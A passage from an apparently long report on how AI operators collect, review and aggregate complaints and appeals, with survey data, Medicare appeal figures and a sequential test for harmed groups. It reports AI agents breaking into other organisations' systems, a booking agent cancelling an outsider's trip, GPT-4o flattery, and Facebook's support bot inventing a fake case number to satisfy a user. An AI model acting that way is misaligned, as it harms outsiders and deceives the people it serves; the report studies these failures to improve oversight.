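All three companies also had rating buttons inside their chatbots, but these don't help someone outside the conversation. Of the routes listed here, Google's legal process was the most clearly open to people without an account. It might have helped the schoolteacher if Google ran the chatbot and the false conviction counted as defamation where she lived. It would not have helped the partner of the man who was told he was the chosen one, because telling him that was not illegal. The companies may have changed their forms since January 2026.

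Smaller companies often offer fewer ways to report problems. Piao, Li and Woods looked for the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no established way to report even a security problem (*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 2025).

Operators that make decisions about people can publicise a channel more easily, because they already write to those people. A lender can explain in its refusal letter how to report a mistake. An operator can also ask people directly instead of waiting for reports. The hospital system in the scribe study surveyed physicians about scribes from several companies, and 279 replied. Some described invented diagnoses, while others praised the accuracy of the notes, which people seldom do on a form for reporting problems.

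### What the form asks for

Clicking thumbs down takes a second, but the operator cannot tell from the click whether the answer was false, rude or a pointless refusal. A written comment can explain the problem and why the answer didn't fit the situation, for instance that the customer asking about BB guns was in a shop that sells them. But a comment takes more effort to write, and someone has to read it. If one in ten thousand of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users wrote a comment, OpenAI would receive 80,000 a week.

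The design of the form also affects what people write about. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 respondents who had used the text box why they had last used it. The main motive was to contribute to the development of AI, followed by commenting on a particular use and reporting a technical fault. Social or ethical concerns came last among the motives listed, even though OpenAI had specifically invited feedback about harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this to the design of the feedback system, which encourages quick individual ratings of answers and gives users no way to discuss a problem with each other. This explanation is hard to test with a survey of one product, and perhaps most people who wrote comments simply had technical problems.

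People who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, so an operator that relies on text boxes may hear disproportionately from enthusiasts. Only 11.2% of those who wrote comments said OpenAI had followed up, though most of those who got a response were satisfied with it.

By May 2024, ChatGPT was showing users a list of categories after a thumbs down, instead of the text box it had shown before. Counting categories is much easier than reading comments. But the operator writes the list in advance, so like any such check, it can miss problems the operator didn't anticipate. A user whose problem isn't listed may pick the nearest category or give up. Adding a text box to the list prevents much of this loss of information.

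Researchers who test AI systems usually have more to report, and special forms exist for them. Dai and colleagues mention one, a flaw-reporting worksheet that Longpre and co-authors published in 2025. The FLARE-AI project built on that work with an online form. It defines a *flaw* broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to break a stated or unstated policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet.

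Existing forms vary widely in length. Bugcrowd's had 7 fields, 4 of them compulsory, while the form from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, had 53, with 15 compulsory. People who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted detailed ones. To fix a problem, a developer needs to know which model and version was involved, and whether the person reached it through the company's own website, a direct connection or somebody else's product. The person's country may also matter, because laws differ. Most of the forms asked only for the name of the model, or left reporters to add the rest in their own words.

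People reporting problems wanted short forms. Many could not supply details about the model, since a shop's customers have no reason to know whose model is behind its chatbot. If the form requires the model's version, they cannot submit it. Security researchers suggested letting people answer "unknown", which takes the operator some time but lets them submit the report.

FLARE-AI's form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the problem has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The later questions depend on the answers, and only about six fields are compulsory. The reporter can then send the finished report to several companies and public databases at once, which saves a lot of work when a trick that defeats one company's safety rules also works on others' models. The form also separates harm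 to an individual from harm to society. Its developers added this distinction after academics pointed out that a fault such as sycophancy can look minor in one conversation but be serious across millions.

Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed confusing terms and other obstacles. This is reasonable evidence that experts can use it. Nobody has yet measured whether the form increases the number of reports, and the designers' claim that it also suits everyday users needs to be tested with them.

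### Whether reporters must give a name

Only 3 of the 12 forms allowed anonymous reports. One was Anthropic's security form. The other two belonged to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps companies deal with security flaws, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm.

Some people will not report under their own name. A nurse may worry about criticising software her employer has just bought, and the chatbot user's partner may not want a company to know who is having delusions. An operator that requires names will tend to miss reports about employers and private matters. Such reports are also less likely to turn up on social media.

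However, staff cannot ask an anonymous reporter what happened next, and they find it harder to tell one person with twenty complaints from twenty people with one each. Anonymity also makes most appeals impossible. The loan applicant has to say who she is if she wants the lender to change its decision about her.

A sensible reporting channel would therefore require a name for appeals and make it optional for other reports. Longpre and colleagues took a similar approach with FLARE-AI, which encourages reporters to leave contact details but does not require them. An operator could also give anonymous reporters a case number so they can come back to answer questions and see what happened.

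### What evidence to require

A complete transcript is the best evidence of a bad conversation because engineers can see what the user asked and try it themselves. A user inside the app can attach the conversation with one click, and some developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted forms to generate a session link automatically. Attaching the conversation can also give engineers permission to read it, which mattered during Anthropic's problems in 2025.

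The schoolteacher has no transcript, only a parent's account of what the chatbot said. A useful form would let her report the claim about her and roughly when it appeared. Staff could then ask the chatbot about her themselves.

Operators also lose true reports if they accept only problems that they can reproduce. Suppose a chatbot invents the conviction in 2% of its answers about the teacher. An engineer who asks about her ten times will see it with a probability of

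1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

If a fault appears in about 2% of answers, an engineer would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An engineer who stops after ten normal answers will usually close a genuine complaint.

Some harms also build up slowly. Dai and colleagues distinguish reports about a single exchange from reports about a long series of them, such as two weeks of messages about being a chosen one. A form that asks for one prompt and one answer is poorly suited to the second kind of report. The user's partner may not have access to the messages, and the user may have private reasons for not sharing them.

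A person who attaches a sexual image of a child to a report may be breaking the law, because possessing such images, including artificial ones, is a crime in many places. Few of the 12 forms gave any guidance about this. FLARE-AI stops such a report and directs the person to the proper authorities. This protects the reporter, but the developer may not learn that its model can produce these images. Child safety experts suggested adding a second report, naming the model and the type of problem without including the images or describing them in detail.

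### Whether to pay

A *bug bounty* is a reward for reporting a fault, usually a security flaw. Finding a serious flaw can take days of skilled work, and some people won't do that work for an operator that pays nothing. Earlier research that Piao and colleagues cite found that bounties increase the number of reports, often at a lower cost than extra spending on in-house security.

The catch is that people look for what the operator pays for. Only 18% of the 264 companies mentioned AI risks in their policies at all. Where policies did deal with these risks, they were much more likely to cover attacks on the company's property than bad answers:

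| Problem | How often it was in scope |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by sending it many queries | 90% |
| Hiding instructions in material that the model reads | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Talking a model out of its safety rules | 27% |
| False statements presented as fact | 17% |

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving AI companies. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, while the policies focused on technical weaknesses. A company can have good reasons for this focus, because it can tell whether someone has copied its model but would struggle to price each false statement by a chatbot that produces thousands of them. Still, a bounty of this kind would pay nothing for a report of the schoolteacher's false conviction, and a misfit hardly ever qualifies because the system is doing what its designers intended.

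When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it ran a competition for feedback about risks and harms and gave the winners $500 in credit for its services. In 2024 Anthropic began offering bounties for reports of safety problems in its models, but only to people it invited.

Payment also attracts people who exaggerate or invent problems, so staff have to check claims more carefully. Bounties usually reward only the first person to report a fault. This makes sense if the aim is to fix it once, but it discourages the repeated reports that would show how many people the fault affects. For ordinary users, Dai and colleagues suggest that an operator could instead publish summaries of the reports it receives, so that people see a point in adding their own. The summaries might also prompt people to report whatever is already getting attention.

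No one type of channel is enough for a system with many kinds of affected people:

| Channel | Who can use it | What the operator receives | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs buttons | Users, during a conversation | A quick verdict on a known answer | The reason, and harm to anyone else |
| Free-text form | Users, or anybody if it is on a public page | An account of the problem and the person's circumstances | People who do not find it or have no time to write |
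| Flaw report | Mainly researchers | Technical detail that engineers can check | People who cannot answer technical questions |
| Bug bounty | People who look for security flaws, sometimes by invitation | Skilled work on the problems it pays for | Misfits and most complaints about content |

For a public chatbot, a reasonable minimum would be thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with an optional text box, plus a short public form that accepts reports without an account or a transcript. Flaw reports and bounties are worth adding for specialists, but they do not replace the buttons or the form.

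### When an AI agent affects an outsider

All these channels depend on the affected party knowing which system caused the problem. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim may not know which system did it, or even that a break-in happened.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI itself noticed the June intrusion. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, and OpenAI warned the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September.

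Hugging Face had the skill to detect an agent and had an audience for its announcement. A small business with the same problem might see only strange activity in its records. It cannot complete an operator's form if the first compulsory question is "Which of our products did you use?" A form for outsiders should accept the time of the incident and whatever technical traces the victim has, and the operator should then search its own logs for a match. Operators also need a way to warn affected organizations. An address for urgent security warnings might have shortened the day and a half that OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread.

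An agent doing an ordinary job can also harm people who never used it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The customer who instructed the agent can see what it did, and the operator may have a complete record, but the other passenger may not know that an agent was involved.

Shi and DiFranzo searched 63 public documents about AI agents for ways a person could challenge an agent's action and obtain a review or a remedy. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and policy frameworks. Only one document clearly described such a process, and it was not a research paper. It was about designing AI systems that people can contest and did not describe a working agent. By contrast, 40 documents clearly described the tools an agent could use,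 37 clearly described how to record its actions, and 30 clearly acknowledged effects on third parties.

These numbers do not show that only one operator in 63 lets outsiders complain. One person did the coding, the researchers chose documents that were rich in technical detail, and many of the papers were about how to make agents work. Companies may also have unpublished procedures, though these are of little use to a passenger who has never dealt with the company. Shi and DiFranzo found partial signs of a way to object in another 28 documents. This category could include a feedback form with no stated review process.

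They argue that an affected outsider needs to know what the agent did to them, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get errors corrected. A reference number should connect the complaint to the operator's record of the action. In the passenger's case, the cancellation notice could include the number and a link for disputing the change. She does not need the whole record, which may contain the other customer's messages and payment details.

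## Checking and answering individual reports

When the passenger disputes the AI booking agent's cancellation of her trip, the operator has to acknowledge the dispute, decide how urgent it is, find out what happened, and send her a decision with reasons. Most of this is ordinary complaints work, but an AI system may not repeat its mistake when staff test it, and another AI system may be answering the complaints.

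### Acknowledging and ranking reports

An acknowledgement should include a case number and a date by which the person will get an answer. The number is useless unless it leads to a record that a staff member will open. In 2026 KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported on Daniel Fisk Bennett, a video maker who was having trouble getting paid by Facebook and needed to change the name on his page to his legal name. He spent days with Facebook's AI support agent without resolving the problem. When he pushed for a human, the bot told him it was "actually escalating it" and gave him a case number. He asked whether it had only claimed to create a ticket, and it replied that it had "generated a fake Case ID" and offered to try creating a real request.

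The name change went through about a month after the trouble began, while KIRO 7 was interviewing him. Meta, which owns Facebook, did not respond to the station's three requests for comment.

The bot's confession is weak evidence on its own. A language model that invents a case number to please a customer might also agree with a customer who suggests that it lied, and only Meta's records could show whether it invented this one. Either way, Fisk Bennett could not tell a real ticket from an invented one. Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that a made-up number that satisfies the customer is a valid solution by the measure such chatbots optimise. If Fisk Bennett had believed the bot and stopped asking, a metric of resolved conversations might have counted his as a success.

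An operator can prevent this failure without a better model. The ticketing software, rather than the chatbot, can create the record and display the case number, and a filter can remove from the chatbot's answers any case number that matches no record.

Staff then have to choose which reports to read first. At ten minutes each, 80,000 written comments a week would keep about 330 people busy full time. The most important factors are how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it later. A wrong dose in an AI scribe's note needs attention within hours, because the patient may take it. A schoolteacher can lose her job over a false conviction, and a correction next month may not get it back. A shop chatbot's refusal to discuss BB guns can wait. The passenger's case becomes more urgent as her travel date approaches.

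It makes sense to rank reports by the harm they would involve if true, even when they are unconvincing. A report of a dangerous dose that has a one-in-ten chance of being true deserves a check before a report of rudeness that is certainly true. The operator can also act before it knows who is right, if the action can be reversed. Within the hour, it could stop the chatbot from making claims about the schoolteacher's criminal record, then lift the block if the conviction turned out to be real.

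### Reproducing the problem

If the operator has stored the conversation, staff can check what the chatbot said without having to reproduce it. They still need to run tests to find out whether the problem continues and what triggers it.

A lender's scoring model is usually easy to test, since the same version gives the same score to the same file. But the test also repeats any mistake in the file, so a matching score is poor evidence that the applicant should have been refused.

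A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so ten normal answers do little to rule out a false conviction that appears only 2% of the time. An engineer who had thought the fault as likely as not would still have to put its probability at

(0.5 × 0.98¹⁰) / (0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 45%.

After 150 normal answers it would be about 5%. A script can easily ask 150 times, so the engineer has little reason to stop at ten. But the calculation holds only if her questions resemble the original one. The stranger may have asked in different words or at the end of a long conversation, or the chatbot may have been using its memory of his earlier chats.

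The system may also have changed since the report. Anyone who tested a complaint about GPT-4o's flattery after OpenAI rolled back the update would have been using a different model with different instructions. To check old reports properly, an operator has to keep earlier versions of the model and their instructions, settings and tools.

Staff may be unable to reproduce a reported problem even when they test the right version of the system. When Anthropic's routing fault began, for example, an engineer's test would almost certainly have gone to a healthy server. Staff should then record that they could not reproduce the problem under current conditions, not that it never happened. They may also have to remedy harm the old version caused, such as a customer's lost money, even after the fault is gone.

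If the reporter has no transcript, the operator's staff may be able to find the statement by searching the chatbot's logged answers for the teacher's name near words such as "convicted" or "prison". This means searching strangers' conversations, but the software could show staff only the sentences about her. Once the operator has deleted the logs, staff may only be able to check the report by questioning the chatbot repeatedly.

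### Fault, misfit or misunderstanding

In a *fault*, unlike a misfit, the system fails to do what its operator intended. A report may also result from a *misunderstanding*, in which the system worked properly and its design suits the case, but the person misread the result.

Staff should check the facts on file before they examine the model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that the source of an error sometimes lies outside the model's internal logic. For example, a loan applicant's salary might be mistyped. Even if the lender explained exactly how its model weighs income, the applicant wouldn't discover the error unless the explanation included the salary figure the model had used.

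Even if the facts are right, the model may have misjudged them. Freiesleben and colleagues describe four levels of evidence against a decision, and argue that the usual explanations of a model's output provide only the two weakest, even when people add their own intuitions. At best, such an explanation shows that the model misjudges some similar applicant. Stronger evidence can come from *predictive multiplicity*, where several models with about the same overall accuracy disagree about the same person. If the lender trained five such models and three would approve her, her refusal would seem to depend on which model the lender happened to use.

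The strongest ground for contesting a decision is evidence that it rested on a wrong prediction of what the person affected will do, even if her file supports that prediction. A signed contract for a better-paid job might provide this evidence, and she can easily send it in. A reviewer who waits for her to prove a fault in the model will hardly ever find one, because she cannot train five models to do so.

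Some complaints are misunderstandings. An applicant may blame her postcode for a refusal when the lender doesn't use postcodes, and then she only needs a clear explanation. If fifty applicants make the same mistake, though, the refusal letter is probably confusing. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for people who work in content moderation, lists learning how well users understand the rules among the benefits of appeals. Calling a complaint a misunderstanding is the easiest verdict for the operator because nothing has to change, so a second person should recheck a sample of these cases.

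### What a fair review needs

A common complaint about appeals is that nothing happens. The researcher Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed a platform's decision, according to *Designing for Contestation* (2021). *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) reports their complaints that the instructions for appealing were unclear, that some people never got a reply or a resolution, and that they could not reach a human.

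A human reviewer helps only if they can change the result. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) defines human intervention as requiring both the competence and the authority to change it. A support worker who can only forward messages lacks that authority. When the usual rule doesn't fit a case, the reviewer also needs permission to depart from it.

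In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri sets out further conditions and warns that without them an appeal can become an empty formality. The people who hear appeals inside a company should work separately from those who made the decisions, and an outside body should be available if the appeal fails. Reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model where the decision depends on it. Deadlines should be short and public, and a company's silence should not count as a refusal. The reply should connect the facts of the case to published criteria, and a successful appeal should lead to a remedy. Abiri also wants a public register of appeals, their results and any rules that changed because of them.

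A lender might write: "We had recorded your salary as $24,000. Your payslip shows $42,000. With the correct figure your score is 0.85, and we have approved the loan." The applicant can check every part of this reply, but she would have nothing to check if the lender wrote only that an algorithm had reviewed her application again and confirmed the decision.

If a reviewer instead approves her because of the new job contract, he should record the exception so that the next applicant with a contract gets the same treatment. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) similarly argues that treating people who flag other users' posts consistently would make moderation seem fairer.

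Much of this advice draws on research into procedural justice, which studies how people judge a decision by how it was made. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, describe two explanations from that research for why people value procedure. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in 1975 that people value it for the control it gives them over the outcome. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that people also value it because they see their treatment as a sign of whether an authority respects them. Robert Folger found in 1977 that people who had a say felt less unjustly treated even when it did not improve the result.

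Folger's finding suggests that customer satisfaction can be a misleading measure of an appeals process, because an operator might be able to make people happier by listening politely and never changing a decision.

### Do appeals make people feel fairly treated?

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on content moderation that compared several kinds of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeals improved participants' views of how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decisions were, or made them feel more in control.

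Participants who appealed and lost did not feel better for having appealed. Their written appeals suggest one reason. They contested the decision about their post, but they also objected to the aims of moderation, the use of automation and inconsistency across the platform, and a second look at one post cannot settle those complaints. A simpler possible explanation is that, as *AppealMod* (2023) points out, the scenarios were hypothetical and the appeals could not change the unfavourable result. The finding therefore leaves open how participants would have felt about a process in which they could win.

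Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They described a fictional loan process to 267 people, varying whether it included explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight did, and further analysis suggested that oversight might even make the process seem less consistent and more biased. Some participants felt they had little voice or influence over the outcome even when they could appeal.

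The human's role may explain the result on oversight, since the human in the loan scenario checked only the cases where the AI was unsure. When Yurrita, Verma and colleagues asked 223 people about a city's search for illegal holiday rentals, participants rated a human working with an AI as more capable and more benevolent than an AI alone. Participants who rated the decision-maker as more capable also tended to find the process fairer.

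Wang and colleagues separated the appeal from the other features of a system. They recruited 1,919 US job seekers and asked each of them to choose eight times between two imaginary AI hiring systems. The researchers varied the features at random and measured how much each one raised the probability that applicants would choose a system:

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in probability of choice, in percentage points |
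|---|---|
| It wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision instead of the AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks the system for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued an appeal about equally at every error rate, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than three percentage points. If applicants wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. The result fits the idea that people value an appeal partly as a sign of respect.

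Wang and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that applicants trust appeals less when a system makes many errors. The descriptions included the availability of a second review, but not how often it succeeded or how long it took. The choices were also hypothetical.

In these experiments, people tended to prefer a system with a right of appeal when they read about it in advance. The experiments did not follow people through a real appeal they could win, and they cannot show whether reviewers reached the right answer.

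### What appeals reveal about people who do not appeal

US health insurance provides unusually good data on appeals. US Medicare is a public insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many members choose a Medicare Advantage plan, run by a private insurer. These plans often require *prior authorization*, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses the figures that insurers must give the government. In 2024, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of these denials, about 470,000. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

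It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of all the denials were wrong, but the figures don't support this, because the people who appealed are not a random sample. Let *u* be the share of the other denials that insurers would have reversed if someone had appealed. The share of all denials that would not have survived an appeal is then

0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × *u* ≈ 0.093 + 0.885*u*.

This comes to 9% if *u* is 0, 54% if *u* is 0.5, and 98% if *u* is 1. The appeal figures are compatible with all three.

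There are good reasons to expect *u* to be below 80.7%. Doctors may save their time for the strongest cases, and patients may accept a refusal that seems reasonable. But some people with strong cases may be too ill to appeal or not know that they can.

Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet more than 80% of appeals succeeded every year. If only the strongest cases had reached appeal in 2019, the additional appeals should have included weaker ones and lowered the success rate. The rate stayed high, which suggests that many people who came close to appealing would also have won, though insurers' rules and members changed over the same period. The trend is much weaker evidence about the millions who were nowhere near appealing.

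A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right either, because the insurer itself decided the appeals in these figures. Success rates ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 95.5% at Centene, for reasons the totals don't show. Independent doctors could estimate the error rate among denials that nobody appealed by reviewing a random sample of them, though this would cost far more than counting appeals.

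AI's role in these denials is unknown. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests and that prior authorization in general can delay care or lead to denials of necessary treatment. But its figures are totals for whole contracts and don't show how many denials AI recommended or made. The government is collecting more detailed data in 2026, broken down by plan and type of service, and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027. Even with those data, researchers would need to know which requests AI handled and what it recommended to learn whether it makes wrongful denials more common.

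### False reports and reviewers who defer

Some reports are false, and organised groups can send them in large numbers. For example, supporters of a politician with a real criminal conviction might send 5,000 complaints that a chatbot is lying about it. The number of complaints is poor evidence about whether the politician has a conviction, so an operator that automatically blocks any statement with enough complaints would remove a true one. Staff can avoid this by checking the court record once and giving all 5,000 people the same answer.

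Staff should be careful about dismissing complaints just because they look alike. Thousands of users complained about GPT-4o's flattery in similar terms because they had run into the same problem. Malicious groups can also exploit temporary blocks, so a block should expire soon unless a person confirms that the complaint has some basis.

Another response, proposed in *AppealMod*, is to make appeals take more effort so that moderators have fewer to handle. This may deter people who are abusive or not serious, but it will also deter people who are ill, busy or bad at writing. Only about one in nine Medicare Advantage denials led to an appeal, even though most appeals succeeded.

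Automation can reduce the workload without discouraging anyone, but it may repeat the original mistake. Carolina Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* studied people who had lost posts or accounts, including activists, sex workers and sex educators, and found worrying loopholes in the platforms' automated appeals. A program that reviews appeals is likely to make the same errors as the program that removed the post if both were trained on the same examples. Using software to sort appeals and grant obvious ones is safer than using it to issue final refusals.

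Human reviewers can have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers may defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check, and a study in which human intervention made decisions less accurate. The reversal rate alone is not enough to detect either problem, because a reviewer who overturns 2% of decisions may be checking an excellent system or approving most recommendations without checking them.

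As a precaution, the operator can have reviewers write down their own decision before they see the system's. It can also test them, unannounced, with past cases where it knows the right answer, including some that the system got wrong. If a reviewer upholds the wrong decisions as often as the right ones, the review only adds delay.

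## Telling from many reports whether the system is at fault

A reviewer who finds that a lender mistyped one applicant's salary can correct her file, but that file doesn't show whether the lender makes the same mistake every day. To find that out, someone has to examine many reports together.

Dai and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting*, which they define by three parts. People affected by one particular system report specific experiences with it. The organisation running the reporting channel combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves. It then acts on certain results, for example by rolling back a model, warning staff or preparing a lawsuit.

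Most existing schemes fail to meet at least one of the three conditions. A bug bounty normally ends once engineers fix the reported fault, so nobody combines the reports. The AI Incident Database collects mostly news events about any AI system, so it can be used to count kinds of event but not to describe how one system treats the people it affects. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme in mainstream use that meets all three conditions for an AI system, and their main working example comes from vaccines.

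### Watching for patterns and passing complaints on

Two US health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Patients can report suspected side effects, while manufacturers and health professionals must report them. One heart problem after a vaccination proves little, because unvaccinated people get heart problems too. The agencies therefore look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. When they find one, they investigate and can warn the public.

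The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, forwards complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus to the companies, which normally have 15 days to answer. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), it received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and sent 90% of them to companies. Companies answered 99.6% of those on time. They reported paying money in less than 1% of cases and giving some other relief, such as correcting a credit record, in 37%. In 53% they gave only an explanation.

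The CFPB's method is more useful for someone with a wrong entry on her credit report, because a company has to look at her case. Dai and colleagues object that the method concentrates on settling each complaint and neglects what the complaints show together. They write that, as far as they know, insights from the database have not led to any enforcement or legislation. They also point out that academics have found worrying trends in the same complaints, so the data are good enough to reveal them.

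*The Bureau's Enforcement Work*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lists consumer complaints among the sources the bureau uses to decide what to investigate, along with whistleblowers, other regulators and its own inspections. *Four million complaints*, an archived CFPB post, said that complaints show where the bureau might need to focus enforcement. It also noted that more than half of the published complaints concerned credit reporting, and then mentioned a new rulemaking on that subject. But neither page names an enforcement case that began with a pattern in complaints.

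The advocacy group Consumer Federation of America claims in *Consumer Complaint Process & Database* (2025) that complaints help the CFPB identify patterns, but its example doesn't settle the question either. The example is the bureau's investigation of the bank Wells Fargo, which the group credits to a whistleblower's complaint. That was one insider's tip rather than a pattern of complaints, and the CFPB leaves whistleblower tips out of its complaint totals. The example therefore doesn't contradict Dai and colleagues' statement that they know of no case. It would still be wrong to conclude from their statement that complaints play no part in enforcement, because the bureau may have opened investigations in response to complaint patterns without saying so publicly.

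Such cases have probably become less likely, which makes it less useful to find a pattern in complaints. PYMNTS reports that the US Government Accountability Office found that the CFPB dismissed 17 of its 34 active enforcement actions between February and August 2025. Americans for Financial Reform's *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026), from a coalition that campaigns against the cuts, counts 47 dismissed or terminated cases and one new case under the current leadership.

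### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users

Suppose people over 65 make up 5% of a chatbot's users but send 12% of the reports about dangerous medical advice. The chatbot may give them worse advice, or they may be more likely to report bad advice. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows what an operator can conclude without knowing exactly how likely each group is to report problems.

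*μ*⁰ is the group's share of users, and *μ* is its share of reports. The test is whether *μ* is more than *β* times *μ*⁰, where the operator chooses *β*. The older users make up 5% of users and 12% of reports, so their *μ* is 2.4 times *μ*⁰.

The ratio of reports to harm is *ρ*. If the chatbot harms 10,000 people and the operator receives 1,000 reports, *ρ* is 0.1. This is close to the reporting rate but not identical, because the 1,000 may include false reports. The same ratio within the group is *ρ*ᴳ.

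The number of reports per person is the rate of harm multiplied by the ratio of reports to harm, both for the group and for all users. Dividing the group's figure by the overall figure gives

*μ*/*μ*⁰ = relative risk × (*ρ*ᴳ/*ρ*),

where the relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the group's ratio of reports to harm is at most *b* times the average, then *ρ*ᴳ/*ρ* is at most *b*, and

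relative risk ≥ *β*/*b*.

With *β* = 2.4 and *b* = 1.5, older users face at least 1.6 times the average risk. For example, suppose the chatbot has 100,000 users and harms 10,000 of them, and users send 1,000 reports. The 5,000 older users send 120 of those reports. If they send 0.15 reports per harmed person, instead of the average 0.1, the 120 reports correspond to 800 harmed people. That is 16% of older users, compared with 10% of all users.

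The result depends on *b*, which the operator cannot determine from the reports themselves. If older users might be 2.4 times as ready to report, the guaranteed relative risk falls to 1, and the operator cannot tell whether the chatbot treats them worse. Unequal reporting can also hide harm. A group that suffers twice the average harm but reports each case half as often will send its expected share of reports, so the test will not flag it.

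This worry is realistic, since Dai and colleagues cite research on existing reporting systems in which different groups reported different types of problem at different rates. An operator could roughly estimate *b* by asking a random sample of people from each group whether they had experienced the problem and whether they had reported it. Checking a sample of the reports is less helpful, because it can expose false reports but can't reveal problems that people didn't report.

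### Checking after every report

To find a harmed group as early as possible, an operator needs to check the figures each time a report arrives. Ordinary statistical tests are designed to be run once. If the operator runs one after every report and stops at the first significant result, chance alone will eventually produce a false alarm.

Dai and colleagues avoid this with a test that works like a series of bets. For each group, the operator starts with one imaginary pound and bets against the claim that the group's share of reports is no more than *βμ*⁰. After each report, the operator multiplies the money by

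1 + *λ*(*x* − *βμ*⁰),

where *x* is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it did not, and *λ* is the size of the stake, between 0 and 1. In the chatbot example *βμ*⁰ is 0.12. With *λ* = 1, a report from an older user multiplies the money by 1.88, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.88.

If older users really send 12% of reports, these gains and losses cancel out on average:

0.12 × 1.88 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 1.

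If they send less than 12%, the operator loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that one pound ever grows to 1/*α* pounds is then at most *α*, however long the game goes on, so the operator can check the result as often as it likes.

Testing many groups gives chance more opportunities. To keep the probability of any false alarm below *α*, the operator divides *α* by the number of groups, so the money for a group has to reach (number of groups)/*α* before the operator raises an alarm. Dai and colleagues keep track of the logarithm of the money, which gives a threshold of

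ln(number of groups/*α*).

With 29 groups and *α* = 0.1, the money has to reach 290 pounds, and the threshold is about 5.67.

How long this takes depends mostly on the size of the excess. If older users sent 30% of the reports, the logarithm would grow by about 0.1 per report with a stake of 1, and the alarm would come after roughly 57 reports. If they sent 14%, the alarm would take about 3,100 reports even with the best possible stake. Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so the method adjusts it as reports arrive.

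### Young men and a side effect of the COVID-19 vaccines

Dai and colleagues tried the test on a problem that doctors already understood. COVID-19 vaccines slightly raise the risk of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. Individual doctors first described cases in early 2021, and later studies of reports showed which groups were most affected.

The researchers ran the test on the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis, in the order they arrived. They divided people by sex and age into 29 groups, some of them overlapping, and set *α* to 0.1 and *β* to 2. The test flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12–17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With *β* raised to 3, it flagged men aged 18–29 after 80 reports, on 5 April.

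A flag at *β* = 2 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because of how the researchers chose that number. They used a second formula, which gives a group's absolute rate of harm instead of comparing it with the average:

rate of harm ≥ (*β* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

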